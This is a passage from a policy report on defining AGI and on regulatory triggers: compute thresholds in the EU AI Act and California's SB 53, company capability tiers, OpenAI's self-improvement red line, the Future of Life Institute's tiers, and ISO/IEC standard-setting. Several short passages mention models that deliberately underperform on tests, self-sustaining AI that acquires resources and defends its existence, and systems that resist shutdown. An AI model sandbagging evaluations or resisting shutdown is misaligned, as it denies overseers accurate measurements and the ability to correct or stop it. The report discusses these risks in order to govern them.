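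For the third point, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment on judging how reliable news sources are. Models often reached the same ratings as people, but stayed confident when the evidence was thin, while people held back. This is a real weakness, but the researchers found it by observing behaviour, so it is a reason to improve behavioural tests rather than abandon them. Some of the other evidence is out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggled with long tasks and that their solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombined known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems. METR has since measured much longer time horizons, and Navier–Stokes is not an obscure problem.

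*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, makes the simpler objection that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A ten-year-old has general intelligence, but a machine with a ten-year-old's abilities wouldn't outperform people at most economically valuable work. Chen and colleagues make a good case that current systems have general intelligence in the everyday sense, but that doesn't show that any of them reaches the level OpenAI's Charter requires.

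### Judging the definitions

J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in Mexico, proposes assessing the definitions before assessing the machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, argues that better evidence about AI won't settle the dispute, because the definitions measure different things and rest on different values. A definition fit for public use should do well on five criteria:

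1. *Testability.* Competent people can turn it into a test and agree on the result.
2. *Generality.* It fixes a broad range of tasks in advance, or requires the system to handle conditions that nobody prepared it for.
3. *Autonomy.* It states whether the system must set its own goals or whether responding to prompts is enough.
4. *Comparison.* It states exactly which people, or what other standard, the system has to match.
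5. *Stability.* It gives comparable verdicts over time, and any change applies only to future results.

Each criterion is rated low, partial or high. Aguilera Briones doesn't add the ratings up, because a total would hide the disagreements the method is meant to expose. The Charter's definition, with the ambiguities already described, rates only partial on all five. The popular idea that AI is AGI once it beats "humans" at many tasks rates low on generality, autonomy and comparison, since whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the humans.

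Aguilera Briones then tested a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. The levels of Morris and colleagues, the score out of 100 and Chollet's approach did not, and the claim couldn't be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The analysis used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't settle the claims about Astra, but it shows how two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

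Alongside the ratings, an audit covers who controls the definition: who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. The following table applies these questions to Huang's post and the Marcus and Brundage bet.

| Audit question | Huang's post | The ten-task bet |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | Nobody; the post has none | A sceptic and an optimist together |
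| Who gains from a positive verdict? | Nvidia, as supplier and investor | A charity; the two authors bet on opposite outcomes |
| Who certifies success? | Huang | Judges whom both authors accept |
| Can outsiders check or appeal? | The post offers no way to | Judges may consult anyone; the terms mention no appeal |
| Who may revise it? | Huang, who omitted the test he gave in March | The authors, who published their clarifications; the judges have the last word on the proof task |

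Measured against these questions, the bet is far better governed than Huang's claim. It is much less precise than an exam, though, because judges could easily disagree about what counts as Pulitzer-calibre. The audit records a financial interest so that anyone deciding whether to adopt the definition can consider it, not as proof that the definition is wrong.

The audit matters most to countries that import their definitions. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a country's ability to contest, certify and revise the definitions by which it governs technology. A government can build its own data centres and still measure its progress by an index that a foreign company wrote. A national definition may not solve this, since a ministry or a favoured local company can also choose one that suits its own interests. A country can safely adopt a foreign standard if it can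 audit the standard, take part in revising it and stop using it.

The framework needs more testing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration alone, so nobody knows whether other raters would agree. The criteria are also meant for reaching a defensible public verdict. Someone who wants an early warning of danger could reasonably accept a cruder definition that gives more false alarms.

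### Giving up AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and argue that researchers shouldn't organise their field around the concept at all. They describe six problems, which they call traps, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- *Illusion of consensus.* Because everyone uses the same term, people assume that they share a goal when they don't.
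- *Supercharging bad science.* Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't fail. For instance, a researcher can describe a model as having "imagination" without checking that the test measures anything like human imagination.
- *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers present a choice about which abilities matter as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of the examples.
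- *Goal lottery.* Luck or money, rather than merit, decides which goals win. Neural networks took off partly because suitable chips happened to be available, and companies chase benchmark records because records bring publicity.
- *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on unseen problems.
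- *Normalised exclusion.* The field gets used to setting its goals without many of the disciplines and communities that those goals affect.

The September claims are a good example of the first trap, because Brockman, Huang and their audiences used one word for different things. But most of these problems also exist in AI research unrelated to AGI, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly acknowledge. They use examples and argument to support their claim that AGI makes the problems worse, but they don't measure how much worse.

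These critics want many specific goals instead of one grand one, several approaches to each, and a wider range of people choosing the goals. For example, a hospital project might aim to reduce missed diagnoses of a particular disease. Doctors and patients could then judge whether it had succeeded without deciding whether the software was intelligent.

Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that people often plan around goals they can describe only roughly. A government can prepare for machines that do most office work without setting the exact score at which they qualify. OpenAI's goal of AGI was too vague to test, yet it helped the company decide what to build. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had cancelled Sora, its video generator, because it couldn't give entertainment priority, and that it wanted "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" rather than separate strategies for consumers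 and businesses.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that this is an example of the goal lottery, with one company's commercial priorities setting the direction for a whole field. That is a fair criticism of who chooses the goal, but it doesn't show that a rough goal is useless for planning. If the field does need a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". Almost every AI company would say it already does this, so the phrase would help researchers choose between projects even less than "AGI" does.

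## What a rule could use as its trigger

A law about AGI must specify which systems it covers, but definitions of AGI conflict. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by choosing a different trigger, a measurable fact about a model that makes a rule apply to it. A good trigger takes effect early enough to prevent harm, is hard to game and is possible for outsiders to check. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, does well on timing and checking, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more closely related to the harm, but they require a finished or nearly finished model, and the company that built it usually runs them.

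### Training compute in two laws

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, these include any model with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

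A developer can contest this presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a smaller model that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold ten times higher. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

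California's threshold is also more rigid. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below the threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers it covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

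Besides using compute, both laws require a model to have some generality, but not human-level ability. California's covers only models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. In the EU, models trained for narrow tasks can fall outside the rules for general-purpose AI however much compute they used, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

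### Estimating one model's compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate of a language model's training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

- *C* is the number of operations.
- *N* is the number of active parameters, meaning the adjustable numbers in the model that it uses for each token.
- *D* is the number of tokens it trains on.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains where the 6 comes from. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

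DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. It trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so

$$C \approx 6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (32 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.4 \times 10^{24}$$

This is about 6% below the EU threshold, too close to tell whether the model crosses it. "More than 32 trillion" could mean 35 trillion, which would be enough to cross it. The formula also leaves out some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵. A correction of the same size would put DeepSeek's model just over the EU threshold, even before counting the further training that followed. Someone who mistakenly used all 1.6 trillion parameters would get about 3 × 10²⁶, which is above California's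 threshold too.

A regulator can check such figures with a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the running time. Meta trained Llama on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, in the middle of the usual range, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a developer reported that total but had run the same chips for six months, the regulator would have good reason to ask what else the chips were used for.

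Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, which typically agree to within a factor of two. Cloud companies could confirm the hardware figures without seeing the model. Detecting undeclared training is harder. Regulators would need a register of large computing clusters, identity checks on cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers, and most of this would require cooperation between countries.

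No other trigger in use applies as early as this one. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. A regulator can therefore learn about a powerful model before it exists, though nobody can test it at that stage.

### Why compute is becoming a weaker measure

Compute was a good proxy for ability because larger training runs reliably produced models that were better at predicting text. (In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using this predictive ability, measured as pretraining loss, as a measure in its own right.) But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If a dangerous ability took 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 and the compute needed halved every year, it would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2027, and a model with that ability would fall below the EU threshold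 of 10²⁵.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer before it responds, as OpenAI did with o1. The model's training compute is the same however long it reasons, so a threshold based on training compute misses any ability that depends on the extra time.

A developer could also try to avoid a compute threshold deliberately, by training a large model and using it to teach a much smaller one, a technique called distillation. The Commission's guidelines count the original model's compute towards the smaller model's total, as Technology's Legal Edge reports. They are looser for a company that modifies someone else's model. As a guide, it takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That seems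 generous, because later training can greatly improve particular skills with far less compute.

Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the thresholds, although these problems suggest lowering them. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ for the EU, because the current threshold would overwhelm the regulator and cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, called the current one "outdated" (quoted in Euronews, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the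 threshold, although tens of models were about to exceed it.

A compute threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. No single number can do both for long, which is a good reason to use compute to decide which models to examine and something else to decide what happens to them.

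### Specific dangerous capabilities

That something else could be a list of things a model must not be able to do without strong safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the AGI score out of 100, separate AGI from several other kinds of AI that matter for safety:

- *Pandemic AI* can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
- *Cyberwarfare AI* can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks in several stages on critical infrastructure, such as power grids.
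- *Self-sustaining AI* can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- *Recursive AI* can do all the work of AI research and development without people, and so produce markedly more advanced systems.

Their list also includes superintelligence and "replacement AI", which does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. They point out that some of these types could arrive before AGI and others after.

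A model with no long-term memory can't be AGI by their definition, but it might still be able to attack a power grid in a single session. Another model could match a well-educated adult in all ten domains and be no more able to engineer a virus than most such adults. A rule triggered by AGI could therefore take effect too late for some dangers and too early for others.

The law already provides for capability thresholds, but companies write them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and EU rules, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat,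 and Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The framework has no tiers yet for a fourth risk, harmful manipulation.

To place a model in a tier, OpenAI starts with automated tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold but can't prove that it has crossed one. It then considers other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, and reaches a "holistic judgment". This has some advantages over a fixed pass mark, since OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's ability and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But two honest assessors could reach different judgments from the same evidence, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong.

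Capability tests are also easier to game than a count of operations. A developer can lower a model's score by switching off its tools or giving it too little time. The model may also underperform if someone instructs it to, which OpenAI's framework lists even in its lowest tier for loss of control. And because the tests need a trained model, they come too late to prevent its theft or misuse inside the company during training.

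### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

Recursive AI is especially hard to write a threshold for, because the danger lies in the speed of a process rather than in any one result. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main internal policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards if either of two things happens:

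- A model becomes "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- AI speeds up research so much that a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued in May 2026 that both conditions would be met too late. A model that does AI research better than the best people is already the danger that the threshold should warn about. Under the speed-up condition, six months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 30 months' worth of progress before OpenAI had to stop (the article rounds this to about three years). That assumes the pace never goes above fivefold, which is optimistic if the systems keep improving. Anthropic had used a twofold speed-up as its threshold, which would bring only one year's worth of progress in the same six months.

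The speed-up is also very hard to measure. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months count as "several". Researchers can estimate the rate at which pretraining becomes more efficient only to within a factor of about three, according to the critic, and much recent progress has come from later stages of training, which they measure even less precisely. A company and outsiders could sincerely disagree about whether it had reached a fivefold speed-up, even if it had.

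OpenAI would settle that disagreement itself. Its system card for GPT-5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, names outside evaluators for biological risk, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and determine for itself that the overall risk hasn't meaningfully increased.

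The critic's alternative is to halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would make the decision, which is a real improvement. But the threshold is less precise than it looks, because two months could mean about 350 hours of work or 1,460 hours on the clock. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would take more than seven months to grow from the first figure to the second. METR would also need many tasks of that length, with reliable measurements of how long humans take to complete them, and these would be slow and expensive to collect.

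### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

A proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, comes closer to using AGI itself as a trigger. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025) would make the strictness of legal requirements depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. These match the initials of AGI, which the Institute suggests reading as "autonomous general intelligence".

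| Property | What counts as strong | Examples | Systems that don't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Performs tasks with many steps, or complex real-world actions, without significant human oversight | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4 |
| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones | GPT-4, the game-playing program MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
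| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general model, across a broad range of tasks) | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

The number of strong properties determines the tier, except that a very large amount of compute puts any system in Tier 4.

| Tier | Trigger | Required for training | Required for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
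| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two | Registration with the national authority | Official approval of an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | All three, which the Institute calls AGI | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
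| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

The reasoning is that any one property is fairly manageable, but a system with all three could pursue its own goals across many fields and resist control. The Future of Life Institute compares the Tier 2 assessment to the rules for American nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that the annual risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. It also argues that developers could secure almost all the benefits of AI by building "Tool AI", which people can control as reliably as its risks require. Since each higher tier costs more to comply with, companies would have a reason to leave out properties that a product doesn't need, such as broad generality in a cancer-screening program.

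The proposal is a more complete rule than any of the definitions of AGI because it specifies abilities, a rough level for each, who decides whether a system meets them, and what happens if it does. But it doesn't include a test for those abilities. "Significant" ability to learn new tasks could mean almost anything, and an authority would still have to decide how broad a "broad range" is.

Counting the properties also gives some odd results. MuZero, which plays board and video games, has strong generality and intelligence by the Institute's own examples, so it belongs in Tier 2 with o3. A narrow tool that designed dangerous pathogens on request, better than any human expert, would have only one strong property, so it would be in Tier 1, where nobody has to register or approve its training. The audit before deployment might well detect the danger, but someone could steal the tool before then.

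A more serious problem is that Tiers 2 and 3 impose duties before training begins, but developers can only fully measure a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence after training it. Companies would have to forecast their own tier, and they would have a strong incentive to forecast a low one. Autonomy can also change after release. If a company sold a Tier 2 model that requires a person's approval for each step, a customer could write software that approves every step automatically, which would arguably move the model into Tier 3.

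For Tier 3 systems, the Institute expected AI to become good at writing code and proofs on demand. It has been right about proofs, since Astra put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer can check. But a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and there is no agreed mathematical statement of what it means for a system in the real world never to resist being turned off. The Institute proposes having AI write verifiable programs and deploying those instead of neural networks, whose workings are opaque. Unless that succeeds, Tier 3 would in practice ban AGI.

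The compute cap is the easiest part to apply, and its limit on use addresses a weakness of the EU and Californian thresholds. But the Institute doesn't say whether that limit, 10²⁰ operations per second, applies to each copy of a model or to all copies together. This rate is roughly the full theoretical speed of 100,000 H100 chips. If the limit covers all copies, a modest chatbot could exceed it just by becoming popular. The training limit of 10²⁷ operations is also within reach. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 chips like those that trained Astra would reach it in about 290 days, even if they were only as fast as H100s.

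### AGI in a US statute

At least one law uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. Under Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must draw up a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, analyse which technologies could lead to it, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it and develop defences against their use of it.

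The section's list of definitions doesn't include AGI. It covers "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies. An earlier Senate bill, which Congress Docket summarises, would have called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

Leaving AGI undefined does little harm here because the section imposes no duties on AI developers. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress, and it can do both without deciding whether a particular model is AGI. If Congress had required companies to get a licence before training an AGI, the lack of a definition would have made the law almost impossible to enforce.

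Even the committee's modest task may not get much attention. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and that as of 30 June 2026 no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027. Its members may have to define AGI before they can write a policy for systems that approach it, because Congress did not include a definition.

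## How an international standard is written, checked and made binding

Lawmakers who don't want to put a definition or a test into a law can refer to a technical standard and leave the details to the committee that writes it. The main international committee for AI is SC 42, part of the joint committee on information technology (JTC 1) that ISO and IEC run. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard with the brief definition of AGI, and ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure what any AI system can do, but companies can get a certificate for following it, so it is a good example of how a standard goes from a proposal to having practical force.

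### From proposal to publication

SC 42 dates from 2017, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Its voting members are countries, and each casts one vote through its national standards body, such as the British Standards Institution or the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Cihon explains that an AI researcher who wants to influence a standard can join the national committee that follows SC 42 and then seek appointment to one of the working groups that write the drafts. International associations can comment on drafts as liaison members, but they can't vote.

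*Directives, Part 1* from ISO/IEC (2026) sets out the current procedure, and came into force on 5 October 2026, according to ISO (2026). In the table, "members" are countries that have committed to active work in the committee. Other countries can observe, and can vote in the last two ballots.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee studies a subject that isn't ready for a standard | Up to 24 months | A formal proposal |
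| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened | Two-thirds of members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Not fixed | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Countries comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus among members |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
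| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks | |

With one round of comments, the fixed periods add up to 44 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6 + 6), and the experts need more time to write and revise the text. A project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months is cancelled automatically unless it gets an extension of up to 12 months. To save time, a committee can skip the committee stage. It can also skip the approval stage if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.

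In the later votes, a draft can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. If 30 members vote on an enquiry draft, 21 for and nine against, its 70% support meets the first condition, but it fails the second because 30% of the votes are negative. If ten observer countries also vote in favour, the negative share falls to nine in 40, or 22.5%, and the draft passes. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments don't count. A group of countries with just over a quarter of the votes can therefore block a standard, though no single country can do so alone.

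ISO/IEC define consensus in the committee stage as general agreement with "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. The chair decides whether the committee has reached it. If the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle the question. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto.

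ISO/IEC 42001 went through an earlier version of this procedure. It wasn't on Cihon's January 2019 list of SC 42 projects, so the work took less than five years. The British public could comment on the enquiry draft, apparently over the new year of 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub. The final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the final draft from ISO/IEC (2023). ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December, nearly four months after the due date in the standards catalogue.

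Countries can then adopt the text as a national standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. The European standards bodies also adopted it, and Slovenia published the European version in May 2026.

The new rules also change how committees keep standards up to date. Each standard gets a "stability date", and users can expect it to stay the same until then. For a first edition this date is at most five years away, and each later confirmation can add up to 12 years. A committee can start a revision sooner, but the new text has to go through drafting and voting again. If a document needs frequent changes, ISO and IEC can appoint a maintenance agency to update it. This would suit a test of AI capabilities, which regularly needs new questions.

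### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation's leaders must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks and the impact of its AI systems and decide how to treat the risks. It must also keep records, monitor its performance, run internal audits and correct failures. One annex lists controls for AI, and another explains how to put them into practice.

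The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage risks and opportunities across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, and each organisation chooses its own AI objectives. A company that filters spam and a company that trains a frontier model could therefore hold the same certificate. Two frontier developers could both conform while accepting very different levels of risk, as long as each followed its own procedures.

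A management standard can require a developer to record its risks and investigate its failures. A developer that does both is probably safer than one that does neither, and an outsider can check whether it does so without defining intelligence. But a regulator couldn't tell from a certificate whether the developer's model could attack a power grid.

ISO/IEC 42001 also takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AGI as AI that handles a broad range of tasks with satisfactory performance. That definition therefore formally applies in 42001, but it has little effect there. The standard covers both narrow and general AI, so an organisation can conform to it without deciding whether it has built an AGI.

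22989 hasn't settled how people use the term either. Its definition, read literally, could cover many current chatbots. But *What Is the AI Singularity?*, a blog post by ANSI, which provides SC 42's secretariat, describes all of today's AI, including large language models, as narrow. It reserves AGI for AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a human can, which is close to the stronger sense in the note to 22989's definition. A blog post isn't the committee's official position, but this difference in usage would be a bad sign for a law that relied on the standard to determine which systems are AGI.

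In August 2023, SC 42 also registered ISO/IEC 42102, a project for a taxonomy of the methods and capabilities of AI systems. The taxonomy could give regulators common names for capabilities, but the project's stated scope doesn't mention levels or limits.

### Who checks that a company conforms

The simplest form of conformity assessment is self-declaration, in which a company checks itself and announces that it meets the standard. This is cheap and can work if a regulator may later investigate and punish false claims. A customer can also send its own auditors, as a bank might before it lets a supplier's AI system read loan applications.

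To certify a company, an independent body audits it and issues a certificate if it conforms to the standard. Later audits check that it still does. The company normally pays the certifier, which gives the certifier some reason to be lenient with a valuable client. Accreditation, in which another organisation checks that the certifier is competent and impartial, is meant to counter this.

Auditing an AI developer takes different knowledge from auditing a factory, so ISO/IEC 42006 sets extra requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and had passed its enquiry vote by October 2024.

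These checks are only as informative as the standard behind them. If the standard doesn't specify a test or a pass mark for cyber risk, even an excellent, accredited auditor can confirm only that a developer followed its procedure for assessing that risk, not that the risk is low.

### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), best known for supporting open-source software, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 to supply more of that missing detail. Appia will write public specifications that turn international standards and other frameworks into criteria an assessor can check. The specifications will have two layers, one containing requirements and guidance and the other helping people carry out the assessments. Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens, but not Anthropic or any Chinese company.

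Appia also wants companies to reuse each other's evidence. Suppose a developer sells a language model to a software company, which builds it into an assistant for hospitals. Today the software company and each hospital might all examine the same model. Under Appia's plan, the developer would show once that the model met the relevant modules and pass the evidence on. The software company would assess what it had added, and each hospital would assess how its staff used the assistant.

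This could save a lot of duplicated work, but evidence about a model doesn't always hold for a product built on it. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, and a dangerous capability could also depend on the harness. A test of the model alone might miss what the hospital assistant can do with access to patient records and email.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says evaluators should disclose details including the system they tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to elicit its abilities and the resources available. If Appia requires such details as part of the evidence, a buyer could at least see whether the test covered a set-up like its own.

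Appia's specifications won't be international standards when it publishes them, but ISO and IEC have a quick way to adopt outside documents. A committee chair can start an eight-week ballot to publish one as a Publicly Available Specification, which requires a simple majority of the members voting. The committee must convert or withdraw the specification within six years. A Publicly Available Specification can't conflict with an existing international standard, but it can compete with other Publicly Available Specifications.

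### How a voluntary standard gains force

The most direct way to make a standard binding is through law. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe two common patterns in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the United States, industry experts often develop good practices first, a private body turns some of them into a standard, and a later law or regulation refers to it. The European Union often passes a law in general terms first, then asks its standards bodies to work out the details.

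The EU's AI Act follows the second pattern for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. If a provider follows an official "harmonised" standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply in another way, but then it has to show that its system meets those requirements. A European edition of an ISO standard isn't automatically harmonised, so the European adoption of 42001 doesn't by itself create this presumption.

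This arrangement makes the law depend on the committees' timetable. The European Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist.

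The United States has no comparable federal law for frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

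A new regulator that blocked a model would need a test it could defend in court. O'Keefe and colleagues note that US law prefers privately developed standards as a source of safety requirements, although the government can write its own. The regulator would therefore have good reason to look to existing standards bodies first, but would find little there on dangerous capabilities.

Governments can also require their suppliers to follow a standard. Cihon explains how the US Defense Department does this with a standard for managing complex systems over their lifetime. Officials cite it when they invite bids, put it in the contract and later use it to judge whether the contractor has complied. They can leave out parts that don't fit the project. Large companies can make similar demands of their suppliers.

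Insurance and liability give companies a more indirect reason to follow a recognised standard. One that does may pay lower premiums and find it easier to defend itself in a lawsuit. The chief executive of Armilla AI, an Appia member, argues that AI systems become easier to insure as assessors judge them against credible, shared criteria. That is plausible for common failures, such as an assistant that gives wrong refunds, because insurers can compare claims with test results. They cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no claims.

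International trade rules put pressure on governments to follow international standards. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on these standards where they exist and are effective and appropriate, so a new standard can expose even an older national law to a challenge. This pressure is limited in practice. For 2015, Cihon reports about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and only six disputes. The rules also let countries depart from a standard for urgent reasons of safety or national security, which a government could easily cite for advanced AI.

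Most of these routes depend on a sale. The trade rules cover products and related processes, so they don't apply to basic research. Procurement requirements don't apply to a model that its developer keeps for internal use, such as the one OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A standard for recursive self-improvement inside a company would probably need a law to make it binding.

### Testing Cihon's case for existing bodies

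Cihon argued in 2019 that governments didn't need to wait for a new international agency. ISO, IEC and IEEE already had ways to bring experts to agreement, and treaties, laws and markets already spread their standards. If countries later created a specialised AI agency, it could take over the existing standards. Cihon expected SC 42 to matter more than IEEE, because governments have more influence in it and more ways to enforce its standards.

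He also thought that companies would write standards that helped them sell products, but that standards for safety in fundamental research had no precedent and were unlikely to appear without a deliberate effort. Among leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft took part in the US committee that follows SC 42, and none took part in the British one.

The next table compares SC 42's work in January 2019 with what it has produced since. The information on its later work comes from ISO, ANSI and the *SC 42 Business Plan* (2024).

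| Subject | January 2019 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology (22989) | Working draft | Published in 2022 |
| Framework for machine learning (23053) | Working draft | Published in 2022 |
| Robustness of neural networks (24029) | Overview report in preparation | A second part published by 2024 |
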